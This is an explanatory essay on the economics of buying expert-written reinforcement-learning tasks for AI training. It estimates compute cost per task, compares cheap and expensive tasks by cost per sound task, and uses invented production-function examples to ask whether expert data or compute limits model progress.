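There may still be a shortage of people who can set problems for the best models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, told Fast Company that he wrote problems he was convinced no model would solve within two years, then gave them to the latest version of ChatGPT, which answered in half an hour. He is as qualified as before, but fewer of the problems he can write are hard enough to be useful. This kind of shortage might not show up in total hours or average pay, because a company can hire thousands more professionals without finding many who can still stump a leading model.

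### How much compute a task uses

A developer may pay a lot for a task because using it in training is expensive. Erdil and colleagues expect each task to go through five runs of 64 attempts, which they estimate cost $2,400 in total. An attempt that produces 500,000 tokens costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, so each run costs $480.

The figure of 500,000 tokens is a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues saw about 100,000 tokens per attempt on leading companies' tasks and expected this to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the total is $480.

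The estimate uses a figure of 64 attempts taken from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 per question for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts of 500,000 tokens, the total would be $600.

The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4, so it includes any profit, and such prices can be much higher than the cost of running a model. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price because a developer could sell the computing time instead of using it for training. This is reasonable for a company with more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic says it has. But the calculation covers only the cost of producing the attempts, not the cost of updating the model's weights afterwards.

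They conclude that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 using it. Whether that is right depends on how much more reliable an expensive task is. We can compare tasks by

cost per sound task = (price + compute) / share of tasks that are sound

Suppose 50% of $500 tasks and 90% of $1,500 tasks are sound. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones for commercial tasks.

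| Compute per task | $500 tasks, 50% sound | $1,500 tasks, 90% sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,667 |
| $600 | $2,200 | $2,333 |
| $2,400 | $5,800 | $4,333 |

When compute costs $2,400 per task, the more expensive tasks are the better buy because the developer wastes less compute on faulty ones. This holds as long as more than 67% of the expensive tasks are sound. But if compute costs less than $750 per task, as it would with 16 attempts, the cheap tasks are the better buy.

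A developer could also check the cheap tasks before training. Suppose a perfect check costs $300. Two $500 tasks and two checks cost $1,600, and the developer then spends $2,400 of compute on the one sound task. The total is $4,000, less than the $4,333 for the expensive kind of task. Real checks miss some faults, and training on a faulty task can give a model bad habits as well as waste compute, so this estimate makes the cheap tasks look somewhat better than they are.

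In this example, when the compute cost per task rises from $600 to $2,400, a carefully made task becomes worth more to the developer, even though experts are no scarcer. A rise in the price of expert tasks may therefore mean that training has become more expensive.

### Why a small share of spending can still limit progress

Expert data may still be important even though compute takes up most of the budget. DePue refers to "O-ring logic", which economists named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one cheap part can make the whole product fail, its cost is a poor measure of its importance.

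An invented example shows how much the relation between data and compute matters. A company has $20 billion and spends D billion on expert data and C billion on compute. Its model's capability, Q, might follow either of two formulas:

- If more compute can partly make up for less data, Q = D^0.05 · C^0.95.
- If the company needs $19 of compute for every $1 of data, Q is D or C/19, whichever is smaller.

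Under both formulas, the company does best if it spends $1 billion on data and $19 billion on compute. An outsider who saw only the budget couldn't tell which one was true. But a change in data or compute has very different effects:

| Change from the best split | Compute can partly replace data | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much data | Q falls by 3% | Q falls by 50% |
| Twice as much data | Q rises by 4% | No change |
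| Twice as much compute | Q rises by 93% | No change |

Real training probably falls somewhere between the two. A model that already solves all its RL tasks learns almost nothing from more attempts, so it needs new tasks. But developers can use compute to filter web text, generate synthetic data or check existing tasks, which makes up for some of the missing expert work.

Even under fixed proportions, expert data limits progress only when the company can't get more of it. If the company doubles its compute and can buy another $1 billion of equally good tasks, it can double Q. But if no more good tasks are available at any price, the extra compute is useless, and the data it bought with 5% of its budget determines how capable the model can be.

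#### Why high spending proves little

DePue expects AI companies to invest as much in data as in compute. In the example, an equal split would be best if Q = D^0.5 · C^0.5. The company would spend $10 billion on each, and an extra dollar spent on either would raise capability by the same amount, so neither would be the limiting input even though half the budget went to data.

If data gives a better return than compute, a sensible company moves money into data until the returns are equal. High spending on data may therefore show that the data was worth buying, but not that more data would be a better purchase than more compute. Data remains the limiting input only if something stops the company from buying enough of it.

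Quality control may be such an obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that his company could earn more if it weren't so hard to make more tasks at the quality customers require. This is better evidence of scarcity than high prices are, because it identifies something a developer can't quickly buy. But the same difficulty could come from a shortage of people who can manage the work, and the founder didn't say how much the extra tasks would improve a model.

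There is similar evidence that compute is scarce. In the filing that Tom's Hardware describes, Anthropic says it has consistently operated in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It uses the same pool of chips for customers, training and research, so serving more customers leaves fewer for training. A company in this position could be short of both compute and good tasks, and you couldn't tell from its budget which shortage limited its models more.
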